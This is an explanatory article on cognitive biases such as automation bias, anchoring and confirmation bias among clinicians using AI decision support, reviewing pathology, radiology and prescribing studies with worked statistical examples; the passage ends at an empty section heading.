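# Cognitive biases in clinicians who use AI decision support: training against them and monitoring their effects over time

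## How clinicians use AI recommendations and how their errors are counted

AI decision support is software that gives a clinician a finding, estimate, diagnosis or treatment suggestion but leaves the decision to the clinician. Hospitals use it on scans, live endoscopy video and microscope slides, and doctors now also ask large language models about whole cases. Clinicians who use it tend to do better on average than those who don't. But they also make some mistakes they would not have made alone, and reject some advice that would have corrected their own mistakes. Psychologists attribute many of these failures to cognitive biases, systematic errors in thinking that arise when people rely on mental shortcuts. Researchers study how common the errors are, whether training or a different procedure reduces them, and whether months of work with AI change a clinician's own judgement.

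The output clinicians receive varies widely between AI tools. In a colonoscopy, a doctor steers a camera through the large bowel and looks for growths that could turn into cancer. Detection software analyses the camera's video and draws a box around any patch that looks like a growth. The doctor still decides whether the patch is a growth, a fold or a bubble, and whether to remove it.

Pathologists estimate the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue sample because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few. For direct DNA sequencing, the threshold is 25%. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the tumour percentage in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with a working AI model's prediction on the screen. Suppose the true percentage is 20%, the pathologist's own estimate is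 also 20%, and the model predicts 40%. A pathologist who settles on 30%, which is above the threshold, would send an unsuitable sample for sequencing, and the result may be a false negative.

A language model can give a complete diagnosis with reasons. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 US physicians written cases based on real patients and a customised version of GPT-4 that produced five ranked diagnoses and a list of next steps. Checking this output takes more work than checking a box, because the conclusion may be wrong, the evidence for it may be faulty, or something may be missing.

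In all of these settings, the clinician makes the final decision. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) traces this principle to the World Health Organization, which holds that "the final decision should remain with humans". According to AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on healthcare quality, this arrangement turns the clinician from a decision-maker into a reviewer of AI output. Review protects patients only if clinicians do it well and consistently, and AHRQ doubts that they always do. It also raises the possibility that clinicians who review for years will lose skills they once had, which is known as deskilling.

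### Automation bias

Automation bias is the acceptance of automated output without enough checking. The idea comes from aviation research. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes the formal definition, which is the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, as when a doctor removes harmless tissue because the software drew a box around it. An error of omission is missing something the system did not flag, as when a doctor overlooks a growth because no box appeared.

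Omission errors are easy to underrate because nothing on the screen marks them. NHS guidance, *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in artificial intelligence (AI)-assisted clinical reasoning and decision making*, warns that staff under pressure may start to read a missing flag as a sign of low risk. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) reports an experiment that measured both kinds of error in participants who prescribed with correct alerts, incorrect alerts or no software. Correct support cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect support raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to flag a dangerous prescription, participants missed 28.7% more errors than they did with no software.

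Commission errors can be even larger when people have learned to trust the source. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 images with suggestions from a supposed AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and even very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The product was not real, and few hospitals would keep one with that error rate, so the study is better evidence of how much trust can mislead a reader than of how often this happens in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that the size of automation bias varies with the task, the interface and the user's accountability.

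Automation bias covers only the error of following wrong advice. A doctor who dismisses a correct warning also fails the patient, and vigilance against bad advice does not prevent this. The NHS guidance therefore lists dismissal of sound AI output alongside automation bias, alert fatigue and the tendency to trust output that agrees with one's first impression. Part of this dismissal is algorithm aversion, which means giving advice less weight than its accuracy deserves because it comes from an algorithm. When the advice is a number, a clinician may move only part of the way towards it, and researchers express this shift as the weight of advice.

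In Rosbach and colleagues' study, pathologists moved their earlier estimate across the 25% threshold to agree with the model in only 67 of 560 assessments with AI. Of these changes, 29 were for the better and 38 for the worse. Rosbach and colleagues concluded that the pathologists were reluctant to accept contradiction from the model, whether it was right or wrong, and that automation bias was not the main bias in the data.

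Researchers can count two kinds of error in how clinicians use AI advice. In a harmful switch, which many researchers call a "negative consultation", a clinician changes a correct judgement to a wrong one after wrong AI advice. In a missed correction, a clinician keeps a wrong judgement even though the AI advice was correct.

### Who changed whose mind

Both definitions depend on knowing what the clinician thought before seeing the AI output, which many workflows never record. In an AI-first workflow, the clinician sees the output without first recording an independent judgement. In a clinician-first workflow, the clinician records a judgement, sees the output, and then confirms or revises the judgement.

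Everett and colleagues compared physicians who saw the model's answer before giving their own with physicians who saw it afterward. Physicians scored 85% on average when the model went first and 82% when it went second, a difference that could be due to chance. The clinician-first group wrote down their answers before consulting the model, so changes in their scores could be counted. Their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted the model and fell in 12. Some physicians in the AI-first group may also have given up a better idea, but those cases can't be counted because the physicians recorded no answers before seeing the model's.

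Physicians' answers can also influence a language model's. Everett and colleagues instructed the model to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers. Yet in a sample of 29 cases from each group, the model's list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of clinician-first cases, compared with 3% of AI-first cases. This was a small post hoc check, but the difference was large. A model that repeats a physician's hunch has not provided a second opinion, so the record needs to include an answer from the physician and one from the model, each given without seeing the other's.

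The argument here for clinician-first, where clinicians form a judgment before seeing the AI's advice, is about measurement. That order is not automatically safer. De Brito Duarte and Campos point out in *Looking For Cognitive Bias In AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that early advice can act as an anchor, while late advice reaches people who have already formed a firm opinion.

Counting every agreement with a wrong AI prediction as automation bias can greatly overstate the bias, unless the clinician's independent judgement is also recorded. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a trial of lung pathology software, eight pathologists read 658 cases with and without AI, four weeks apart, which gave 5,264 pairs of readings. The displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of them, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the wrong prediction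 in 93 of those 120. In 81 of the 93, the same pathologist had also got the case wrong without AI, so only 12 were changes from right to wrong.

Even those 12 should be interpreted with some caution. The trial recorded 32 changes from right to wrong in all, and its counts imply that at least 19 of them happened while the displayed prediction was correct. Pathologists evidently change their answers from one month to the next for reasons unrelated to bad advice. Recording the first answer minutes before the advice appears removes much of that drift.

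### The same errors over different denominators

In an invented example of the counting, a clinician handles 1,000 cases clinician-first, and an expert panel later establishes the right answer to each. We assume that she never abandons her answer when she and the AI were both right, and never reaches the right answer when both were wrong.

| Before the clinician saw the advice | Cases | Right at the end | What went wrong |
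|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 700 | 700 | |
| Only the clinician right | 100 | 80 | 20 harmful switches |
| Only the AI right | 150 | 90 | 60 missed corrections |
| Both wrong | 50 | 0 | 50 shared errors |
| Total | 1,000 | 870 | |

The clinician alone would have been right in 800 cases (80%), and the AI alone in 850 (85%). Together they reach 87%. A hospital that looked only at accuracy would miss that she accepted 20% of the AI's errors in cases where she would have been right alone, and rejected 40% of its correct answers in cases where she would have been wrong alone. If she had settled every disagreement correctly, they would have reached 95%.

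The 20 harmful switches are 2% of all cases, which is the share of patients affected. A harmful switch was possible only in the 100 cases where her own answer was right and the AI's advice was wrong. She switched in 20% of those cases, and this rate describes how she behaves when such a conflict arises.

If a software update cut those 100 cases to 10 and she still accepted one in five, she would make 2 harmful switches in 1,000 cases. Her rate over all cases would drop from 2% to 0.2%, even though she was no more careful than before.

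Published error rates also depend on which cases are counted. Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of 7%, which they state is 38 of all 560 assessments. The rate must be higher among cases where a harmful switch was possible, meaning those where the clinician was right unaided and the AI was wrong. In the lung pathology trial, the 12 harmful switches were 0.2% of all readings. Based on the trial's own counts, at most 39 readings could have combined a correct unaided pathologist with a wrong AI, so the rate among those readings was at least 12 in 39, or about 31%.

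In August 2026, Chanda, Wies and colleagues published a real study with the same structure as the invented example, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. In it, 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, saw a language model's answer with its sources, and then kept or revised their own. Across 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones; 498 answers stayed right and 105 stayed wrong.

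Chanda and colleagues then restricted each rate to the decisions where a switch could have changed the outcome. When the physician was wrong and the model right, physicians took the correct advice in 110 of 171 cases and missed the correction in the other 61 (36%). When the physician was right and the model wrong, physicians kept their answer in 31 of 48 cases and made a harmful switch in 17 (35%). The remaining 6 of the 23 overturned answers came after correct advice. The second rate is based on only 48 decisions, and the confidence interval for keeping the answer runs from 51% to 78%. The questions were multiple-choice. No comparison group reconsidered its answers without AI, so some of the gain may have come from a second look.

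By their counts, the model alone was 87.5% accurate, so the physicians supervising it were less accurate than the model. The hypothetical clinician did better than these physicians, and may overstate how well real clinicians perform. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises randomised trials of physicians using GPT-4 and finds that the pair does not automatically outperform the model alone.

### Bias, error and reasonable trust

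Not every harmful switch reflects a bias. In the invented example, there are 250 cases where the clinician and the AI disagree and one of them is right. The AI is right in 150 of these, or 60%, so a clinician with nothing else to go on would do best to follow it every time. She would then make 100 harmful switches and no missed corrections, and she would be right in 85% of all cases, compared with 80% on her own. Her policy would be sensible, even though a count of harmful switches would make her look far worse than the clinician in the table.

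The clinician in the table accepts 60% of the correct advice that contradicts her and 20% of the wrong advice, so she can partly tell the two apart from the individual case, which makes her more accurate than the AI alone. Clinicians can reasonably trust a tool to the extent that its record on similar cases supports, unless they have good evidence to the contrary about the patient. Chanda and colleagues apply a similar test. Physicians who deferred indiscriminately would readily accept correct advice and almost never resist wrong advice. The physicians in their study did not fit that pattern, since they resisted wrong advice in about two thirds of cases.

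A single wrong answer after wrong advice is weak evidence of bias. The image may have been poor, the clinician may have been tired, or a reasonable judgement may have turned out to be wrong. A bias pushes judgement in a predictable direction across many cases. To show one, researchers need many cases and a measure of how often the same or similar clinicians make errors on comparable cases without the advice. The prescribing experiment had this comparison, so researchers could attribute the extra errors to the software. A hospital that keeps only the AI output and the signed report has neither the comparison nor the clinician's first answer.

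## Anchoring on the AI's estimate

Anchoring is people's tendency to give a value or diagnosis too much weight just because they have been shown it. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). In one experiment, they spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the number 10 and 45% among people who saw 65. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the number they are shown and adjust away from it, but stop too soon.

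The number on the wheel had nothing to do with the United Nations, so any pull towards it was an error. An AI estimate usually does contain information about the patient, and a clinician who ignored it would often do worse. Anchoring on an AI is therefore harder to prove than anchoring on a wheel. Showing that clinicians moved towards the AI's number is not enough, because good judgement requires some movement.

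The anchor can also be a diagnosis or a risk score. Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026), in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, give the invented example of a radiologist who notices faint spikes at the edge of a breast lesion, a possible sign of cancer. The AI gives the lesion a low malignancy score, so she drops her concern and reports the lesion as probably benign. A biopsy later finds invasive cancer. In another of their examples, which involves no AI, a radiologist assumes that a mass is the harmless cyst from the patient's last scan and overlooks that it has grown.

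### The weight of advice

The weight of advice, which Harvey and Fischer introduced in 1997, measures how far a number has moved someone:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it completely. The pathologist in the earlier example first estimates 20% tumour cells, sees a prediction of 40% and settles on 30%, so her weight of advice is (30 − 20) / (40 − 20), or 0.5. Her estimate has also crossed the 25% threshold for DNA sequencing.

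She didn't need to move that far to change the decision, because a weight of 0.25 would have taken her to the threshold. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards advice on average, which would have put her at 26%. If the model had predicted 28%, she could have moved halfway towards it and still been below the threshold, at 24%. The weight of advice measures how much the AI influenced her estimate, so the same weight can be harmless for one patient and serious for another.

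The formula's denominator is zero when the advice equals the first estimate, so the weight is undefined. Agreement may still make the clinician more confident, and Rosbach's group studied the related problem of confirmation bias in a separate pathology experiment. If the advice is very close to the first estimate, a small change can give a large weight. A pathologist who goes from 20% to 25% after seeing a prediction of 21% has a weight of 5. Someone who moves away from the advice has a negative weight. Many researchers change negative weights to 0 and weights above 1 to 1, which makes the statistics easier but can hide how strongly people reacted.

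Rosbach and colleagues used a normalised version, which divides the size of the change in a pathologist's estimate by the sum of that change and the remaining distance to the model's prediction. The result always lies between 0 and 1, but it no longer shows whether the pathologist moved towards the prediction or away from it. If the first estimate is 20% and the prediction is 40%, a final estimate of 25% scores 0.25, and so does a final estimate of 10%.

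### The pathology experiment

Rosbach and colleagues tested 25 pathologists, two residents and one other member of pathology staff. More than half had over 15 years of experience. They assessed images of breast and bowel cancer tissue, first unaided and later with AI. Both rounds had a 10-second countdown for half of the images.

The AI was a working cell detector. It was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others, partly because the researchers had trained it on only one of the three image collections they used. The screen showed its percentage estimate, the cells it had detected and some example images meant to explain its output.

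The average error in the estimates fell with the AI, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But harmful switches across the 25% threshold outnumbered helpful ones by 38 to 29. This can happen because a correction from 70% to 55% removes a large error without affecting the decision, while a slip from 23% to 27% barely changes the average error but sends the wrong sample for testing.

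Rosbach and colleagues estimated the AI's influence across all 560 judgements with a regression that predicted each AI-assisted estimate from the pathologist's unaided estimate and the AI's prediction. The unaided estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's prediction a weight of 0.44. For the same unaided estimate, the final estimate was therefore about 4.4 points higher when the AI's prediction was 10 points higher. The normalised weight of advice was similar, averaging 0.51. Rosbach and colleagues interpret these results as a moderate anchoring effect.

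### How much weight the AI deserves

They compare their result with the benchmark from earlier research that moving about halfway towards independent, well-intentioned advice is generally rational. This is right if the adviser and the person advised are equally accurate; otherwise, the more accurate one should get more weight.

Suppose that the pathologist's and the AI's estimates are both unbiased, meaning that they are right on average, and that their errors are independent. The pathologist combines them by putting a weight *w* on the AI and 1 − *w* on her own estimate. The variance of her final error is then

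(1 − *w*)² × own error variance + *w*² × AI error variance

and it is smallest when

*w* = own error variance / (own error variance + AI error variance).

If the clinician's errors have a standard deviation of 15 points and the AI's have a standard deviation of 10, the variances are 225 and 100, and the best weight on the AI's estimate is 225 / 325, or 0.69. The table shows the results for other weights.

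| Weight on the AI | Standard deviation of the final error, in points |
|---|---|
| 0 (ignores the AI) | 15.0 |
| 0.30 | 10.9 |
| 0.50 | 9.0 |
| 0.69 | 8.3 |
| 1 (copies the AI) | 10.0 |

A pathologist who moved the typical 30% of the way toward the AI's estimate would be less accurate than the AI alone. With the experiment's weight of 0.44, her error would be 9.5 points. She could reduce it by trusting the AI more, so in this example a researcher would be wrong to call her movement a bias.

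Real errors are rarely independent. Tumour cells are often larger than inflammatory cells and cover more of the image, so a pathologist judging by eye may overestimate their share. Software that counts cells needn't make that mistake, but it may misclassify the same ambiguous cells as the pathologist. If the errors in the example had a correlation of 0.5, the best weight on the AI would rise to 0.86, because the pathologist's less accurate estimate would add little new information. If the AI consistently read 10 points too high, someone would have to correct for that before using the formula.

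The formula also treats overestimates and underestimates as equally bad. Close to the threshold, overestimates are worse because they can lead to a false-negative genetic test, while Rosbach and colleagues describe the consequences of underestimates as generally less severe. A pathologist may therefore have a good reason to be careful about a prediction that would take her estimate over 25%.

The AI's prediction was closer to the truth than the pathologist's unaided estimate in 297 judgements and further away in 234. On these counts, a weight of 0.44, slightly below one half, doesn't look excessive, although the counts don't show whether the AI's errors were smaller overall.

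Rosbach and colleagues also ran the regression separately for judgements where the AI's prediction was closer to the truth and those where it was further away. The weight on the AI was 0.74 in the first set and 0.30 in the second. They take the 0.30 as a sign that pathologists could not fully disregard inaccurate suggestions. But nobody told the pathologists which suggestions were inaccurate, and anyone who gives sensible weight to a useful adviser will give some weight to advice that turns out to be wrong. It would be a better sign of bias if pathologists kept following the prediction on images where the marked cells were visibly wrong.

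The weight of advice also does not show why a pathologist changed her estimate. She might go from 20% to 30% because the marks drew her attention to tumour cells she had overlooked, in which case she has learned something about the image, or only because the screen showed 40%.

### What a second look would have changed anyway

Everyone in the experiment worked unaided first and then with the AI, and nobody did a second unaided round. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from seeing the same images again. Some of the 38 harmful switches may also have been changes of mind unrelated to the AI, like those in the lung pathology trial.

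The missing round also affects the weights of advice. Suppose the true percentage is 25%, the AI predicts 27%, and a pathologist's unaided estimate is 40%. Two weeks later she judges the image again, ignoring the AI. Her first error was unusually large, so the next is likely to be smaller, and she says 30%. She has moved 10 of the 13 points towards the AI's prediction, which gives a weight of advice of 0.77 although the AI had no influence on her. Her new estimate is closer to the AI's prediction because it is closer to the true percentage, which the AI nearly matched.

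This effect can be large. Suppose the true percentages vary between images with a standard deviation of 25 points, and the errors are 15 and 10 points, as in the earlier example. If pathologists ignored the AI and their own errors in the two rounds were unrelated, the regression would still give the AI a weight of 0.62. If half of their error variance came from habits that affected both readings of an image, the weight would be 0.31. It would fall to zero only if they repeated exactly the same errors.

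The observed 0.44 lies within that range. The AI's estimate most likely influenced the pathologists, but the experiment can't separate its influence from ordinary variation between two readings of the same image.

The same problem makes the gap between 0.74 and 0.30 hard to interpret. When a pathologist's first estimate is unusually bad, a second estimate tends to be closer to the truth, and so closer to the AI's prediction when the AI is right. Part of the gap would therefore appear even if pathologists couldn't tell which predictions were good.

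Researchers could have measured the variation by having a random half of the participants do the second round without AI. They could also have asked for an unaided estimate immediately before showing each prediction, so that the pathologist's own judgement had little time to change.

### Time pressure, experience and confidence

Under the countdown, the weight on the AI rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the weight on the unaided estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. The normalised weight of advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54 (p = 0.017). Rosbach and colleagues suggest that time pressure uses up pathologists' attention, so they rely on the AI to reduce their mental load. This explanation fits the theory that adjusting away from an anchor takes effort.

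Another possible explanation is that pathologists should rely more on the AI when they have only ten seconds to look at an image, because their own estimates become less accurate. Without AI, the countdown increased their average error by about 13%. If a pathologist's error rises by that much, from 15 points to 17, while the AI's error stays at 10, the best weight on the AI under the formula rises from 0.69 to 0.74. Hurried estimates may also vary more from one round to the next, which would raise the normalised measure even if the AI had no extra influence.

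Harmful switches were equally common with and without time pressure, at 19 in 280 judgements in each condition. Estimates after a harmful switch were further from the truth with the countdown (27.8 points on average) than without it (19.4 points). Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe. But each group had only 19 cases, and errors varied widely within both, so chance could easily produce a gap this large.

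Earlier experiments on time pressure had conflicting results. Rastogi and colleagues (2022) found that people using AI to predict students' performance stayed closer to the AI's estimate when they had less time. Rieger and Manzey (2022) found that people relied less on automation when time was short. Neither study took place in a hospital, where pressure usually comes from a backlog of cases rather than a time limit on each image.

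Pathologists with more experience relied on the AI less. Rosbach and colleagues divided experience into four bands, and the normalised weight of advice fell by 0.06 with each step up. This implies a difference of 0.18 between pathologists with under 5 years of experience and those with over 15, although only two participants were in the lowest band. Experienced pathologists may have had better reason to trust their own estimates, or their estimates may have varied less between rounds. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that experienced pathologists may also have dismissed good advice.

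The reliance measure was 0.03 lower for each extra point of confidence in the unaided estimate, on a scale from 1 to 5, and 0.08 higher for each extra point in the AI-assisted estimate. The pathologists rated their AI-assisted confidence when they submitted the estimate, after seeing the prediction, so the second association doesn't establish that confidence makes people defer to AI. Ending up close to the AI may have made them more confident. Average confidence did rise, from 3.30 in the unaided round to 3.64 with AI.

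### Wrong categories before and after the first reading

Researchers can get closer to Tversky and Kahneman's wheel by altering the AI's advice themselves, because they then know that the alteration contains no information about the patient. Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues did this in readings by six breast radiologists at one centre from March to June 2024, and published the results in 2026 as *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*.

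The radiologists read the same 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart. They worked alone the first time, with AI the second, and with AI plus heatmaps the third. The heatmaps showed which parts of the image had most affected the AI's output. The AI assigned each mammogram a category similar to BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast finding looks. Without telling the radiologists, the researchers moved 30% of these categories by one step, which made them wrong but plausible. The radiologist saw the AI's category before deciding in half of the altered readings, and only after a first reading in the other half. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* gives the results for both orders.

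| Readings with an altered category | Followed it when the AI came first | Changed a correct first reading to match it |
|---|---|---|
| All radiologists, standard AI | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 61 of 180 (33.9%) |
| Least experienced, standard AI | 41.7% | 38.3% |
| Most experienced, standard AI | 30.0% | 28.3% |
| All radiologists, AI with heatmaps | 32 of 180 (17.8%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

The researchers call the errors in the AI-first column automation bias and those in the other column anchoring. But by Tversky and Kahneman's account, an AI category that a radiologist sees before forming a view is at least as clear an anchor. When the AI comes second, her own first reading could also be an anchor and pull her away from the AI's advice.

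The order may still matter, even though the two columns are nearly equal. A radiologist who saw the AI first and agreed with its wrong category might have chosen that category anyway, so 36.1% may overstate the AI's influence. The other figure probably understates how often radiologists abandoned a correct reading, because the 180 cases include every altered category in that workflow, even those where the first reading was already wrong.

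Those 61 revisions are better evidence of undue influence than the regression weights from the pathology experiment, because the radiologists had recorded a correct answer and then replaced it with one the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The researchers recommend an unaided first reading as a safeguard, but it did not prevent these errors. However, the radiologists had no reason to expect that three in ten categories had been altered, and the level of trust that led to these errors would have served them well with the unaltered AI.

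With heatmaps, both rates fell by about half. But the radiologists always saw the heatmaps last, on their third viewing of the same mammograms, so familiarity with the images could explain part of the drop. The comparison by experience included only two radiologists in each group. Half of the mammograms showed cancer, far more than in screening, and the AI's error rate was artificially high. The researchers therefore present the study as a demonstration that wrong advice sways radiologists, not as an estimate of how often this happens in clinics.

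## Confirmation bias and ending the search too early

An AI can cause an error by contradicting a correct reading, as in the mammography experiment, but it can also do harm by agreeing with a clinician who is already wrong, because the agreement removes a reason to look again. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek or trust information more when it agrees with what one already believes. It can lead to premature closure, ending the diagnostic search once a plausible answer turns up.

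Suppose a doctor sees a breathless patient and suspects a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in an artery of the lung. The AI flags a clot on the scan, and she becomes more confident. She then attributes the patient's fever to the clot and pays little attention to a cough that would fit pneumonia better. She starts treatment and stops looking for other causes. Her confidence should rise when a good test supports her suspicion, but she is biased if it rises more than the result justifies or if she gives contrary findings too little weight.

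AHRQ warns that clinicians may check an AI output less thoroughly when it matches what they already suspect. Health Education England adds that such a match can be falsely reassuring in the kinds of cases the AI handles badly.

Counts of harmful switches and missed corrections don't include this error, because it occurs when the clinician and the AI are both wrong.

### How much agreement is worth

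Suppose a radiologist suspects a clot in 100 patients and is right about 60 of them. She correctly rules out a clot in another 160. The AI flags 90% of the clots and 40 of the 200 patients without one, a false-positive rate of 20%.

If the AI's errors are independent of hers, it wrongly flags 20% of her 40 false alarms, or 8 patients. But blurring from a patient's breathing can look like a clot and may mislead them both. In that case, the AI might flag 32 of her 40 false alarms and only 8 of the other 160 patients.

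| | AI agrees and she is right | AI agrees and she is wrong | Chance that she is right when the AI agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 54 | 8 | 87% |
| Shared errors | 54 | 32 | 63% |

Her suspicion was right 60% of the time before she consulted the AI, so the AI's agreement raises that figure a lot in the first row and hardly at all in the second. She also learns less from disagreement when errors are shared. If the AI does not flag the scan, the chance of a clot falls to 16% with independent errors but only to 43% with shared ones.

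Bayes' rule gives the same result in a form that works for any adviser:

odds that she is right after agreement = odds before × (how often the AI agrees when she is right / how often it agrees when she is wrong)

The odds before are 60 to 40, or 1.5. The ratio in brackets is 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5 with independent errors and 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125 with shared ones. The AI's overall accuracy is the same in both rows, so a hospital can't use it to work out how much the AI's agreement should raise a clinician's confidence. The hospital would need to know how often the AI agrees with its clinicians when they are wrong.

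In practice, clinicians and software probably make some of their errors on the same cases, because cases that are hard for people are often hard for software. The counts in the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues imply that physicians' first answers were wrong in 48% of the decisions where the language model was wrong (44 of 92), compared with 27% of those where it was right (171 of 644).

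High agreement in routine use also doesn't show whether the readings are correct. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists and over 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced AI software for pulmonary embolism. The radiologists agreed with 84% of the AI's positive results and 97% of its negative ones. They could agree this often because both they and the AI are accurate, or because both miss the same clots.

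### Pathologists and an AI that err in the same direction

Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, looked for confirmation bias in estimates of tumour percentage. They used the same design as the anchoring study, with an unaided round followed by one with AI. The number and mix of participants and their average confidence with AI also match, so the two papers very likely analyse the same readings and shouldn't count as independent evidence.

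The researchers called an estimate wrong if it missed the true percentage by more than 5 points. They first selected 216 wrong AI-assisted estimates where the pathologist's first estimate, the AI's prediction and the final estimate all erred in the same direction. For every additional 10 points between the first estimate and the prediction, the final estimate was about 6 points farther from the prediction (a coefficient of 0.61). The pathologists' final estimates were therefore closest to the wrong predictions that were near their own wrong first estimates.

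A pathologist with no preference for advice close to her own estimate would produce the same pattern if she always moved 39% of the way towards the AI's prediction, since she would always leave 61% of the gap. Rosbach and colleagues recognised that a fixed weight could explain the result. They therefore compared wrong judgements where the AI's prediction was within 15 points of the first estimate with those where it was further away.

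| | Prediction within 15 points | Prediction further away |
|---|---|---|
| Number of judgements | 78 | 139 |
| Weight on the AI's prediction | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Weight on the pathologist's first estimate | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.87 | 3.24 |

The researchers conclude that the AI triggered confirmation bias, because pathologists gave its prediction more weight when it was close to their own view. The evidence for this is weak. The two weights on the AI differ by 0.17, and the reported standard errors imply an uncertainty of about 0.18 in that difference, so chance could easily explain it. It is also hard to determine by regression whether the final estimate followed the first estimate or the prediction when the two are close together.

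The two groups also differ in more than distance, because the researchers required the AI to be wrong in the same direction as the pathologist only in the first group. Giving distant advice less weight can also be sensible. This AI made substantial errors on about half of the images, so a prediction 50 points from an experienced pathologist's estimate may well be one of those errors.

The confidence figures fit the proposed mechanism better. Every final estimate in the first group was wrong, yet pathologists rated their confidence at an average of 3.87, compared with 3.64 across all AI-assisted estimates. But images on which a pathologist and an AI give similar estimates may look easier, and the researchers didn't test whether the difference in averages was statistically significant.

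They had expected time pressure to strengthen the bias. Instead, the coefficient from the first analysis fell from 0.65 without the countdown to 0.56 with it, which they interpret as weaker confirmation bias. They suggest that hurried pathologists accepted the AI's predictions whether or not these matched their own view, so automation bias became the dominant bias. The drop is small enough that it could be due to chance. If it is real, pathologists closed about 44% of the gap under time pressure and 35% without it. That is a general increase in the weight of advice and provides little evidence about any preference for agreement.

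### Trusting an adviser because it agrees

In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) gave mental health professionals and psychology students written cases with recommendations from a mock AI system for assessment and triage. Participants trusted and accepted the recommendations more when these matched their initial diagnosis. Those who reported more expertise were more sceptical of recommendations that differed from it.

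This can be rational, because a psychologist who is usually right has some reason to think better of a tool that reaches the same conclusions. The mistake is counting the agreement twice, first as evidence that the tool is good and then, because the tool is good, as further evidence for the diagnosis. To avoid this, she would have to judge the tool on other cases where she later learned the right answer.

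Rosbach and colleagues took their definition of "false confirmation" from a 2024 study by Rikard Rosenbacke, in which medical professionals used AI to judge the risk of recurring ear infections. When the AI confirmed a wrong judgement, almost none of them revised it, and these cases made up two thirds of all errors in the study. Most doctors would probably have kept the same wrong judgement without the AI, so the figure measures errors the AI failed to catch rather than errors it caused.

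Confidence can also rise regardless of accuracy. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the AI suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested a wrong one. Their confidence averaged 1.33 with the AI and 1.09 without it, and it did not vary with whether the AI was correct. The paper reports this increase as significant, although its p-value of 0.058 is just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

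### Premature closure and the unmarked parts of an image

Much of the evidence on premature closure comes from doctors working without AI. Rosbach and colleagues review research that attributes most diagnostic errors to faulty judgement rather than missing knowledge, and identifies premature closure as the most common fault. In one of the studies, Mendel and colleagues (2011) found that 13% of psychiatrists searched mainly for information that supported their preliminary diagnosis, and that this made them more likely to be wrong.

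Conti and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who sees a round, well-defined mass in a young woman's breast. The radiologist labels it benign based on its appearance and the patient's age and orders no further tests, but it is a rare malignant tumour. An AI that also classified the mass as benign could lead the radiologist to end the search even sooner.

AHRQ similarly predicts that clinicians may give less thought to rarer diagnoses when an AI suggests a plausible one. It calls this functional fixedness, which it describes as difficulty thinking beyond the most obvious solution. The prediction is reasonable, but AHRQ bases it on general psychology and not on measurements of clinicians using AI.

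Radiologists have long known a visual form of this problem, which they call satisfaction of search. A reader who has found one abnormality is more likely to miss a second. An AI that marks one spot could have the same effect by supplying the first finding. An unmarked image carries a different risk. Conti and colleagues describe a radiologist in a busy screening session who signs off a mammogram quickly because the AI has marked nothing, and misses a small cancer.

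The prescribing experiment measured omission errors of this second kind, but in a task without images. To test whether radiologists neglect unmarked areas, researchers could compare how often the same radiologists find an unmarked lesion when the AI has marked something else, when it has marked nothing, and when they work without the AI.

AI marks don't necessarily reduce the number of cancers found overall. In MASAI, a randomised trial of AI in breast screening described by Conti and colleagues, radiologists first read each mammogram without the AI's marks, then viewed any it had made. Screening detected 244 cancers in the AI group and 203 in the group with standard double reading. But the AI also decided which mammograms a second radiologist would read, so the trial can't isolate the effect of the marks. Radiologists may also have missed some unmarked cancers.

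Language models can also settle on one answer too early. *CLIMB* (2026) tests them on patients with two conditions. GPT-5.6 identified the condition whose findings came first in the consultation about twice as often as the other, even though both were equally severe and the prompt included an instruction not to stop at one diagnosis.

### Language models that follow the question

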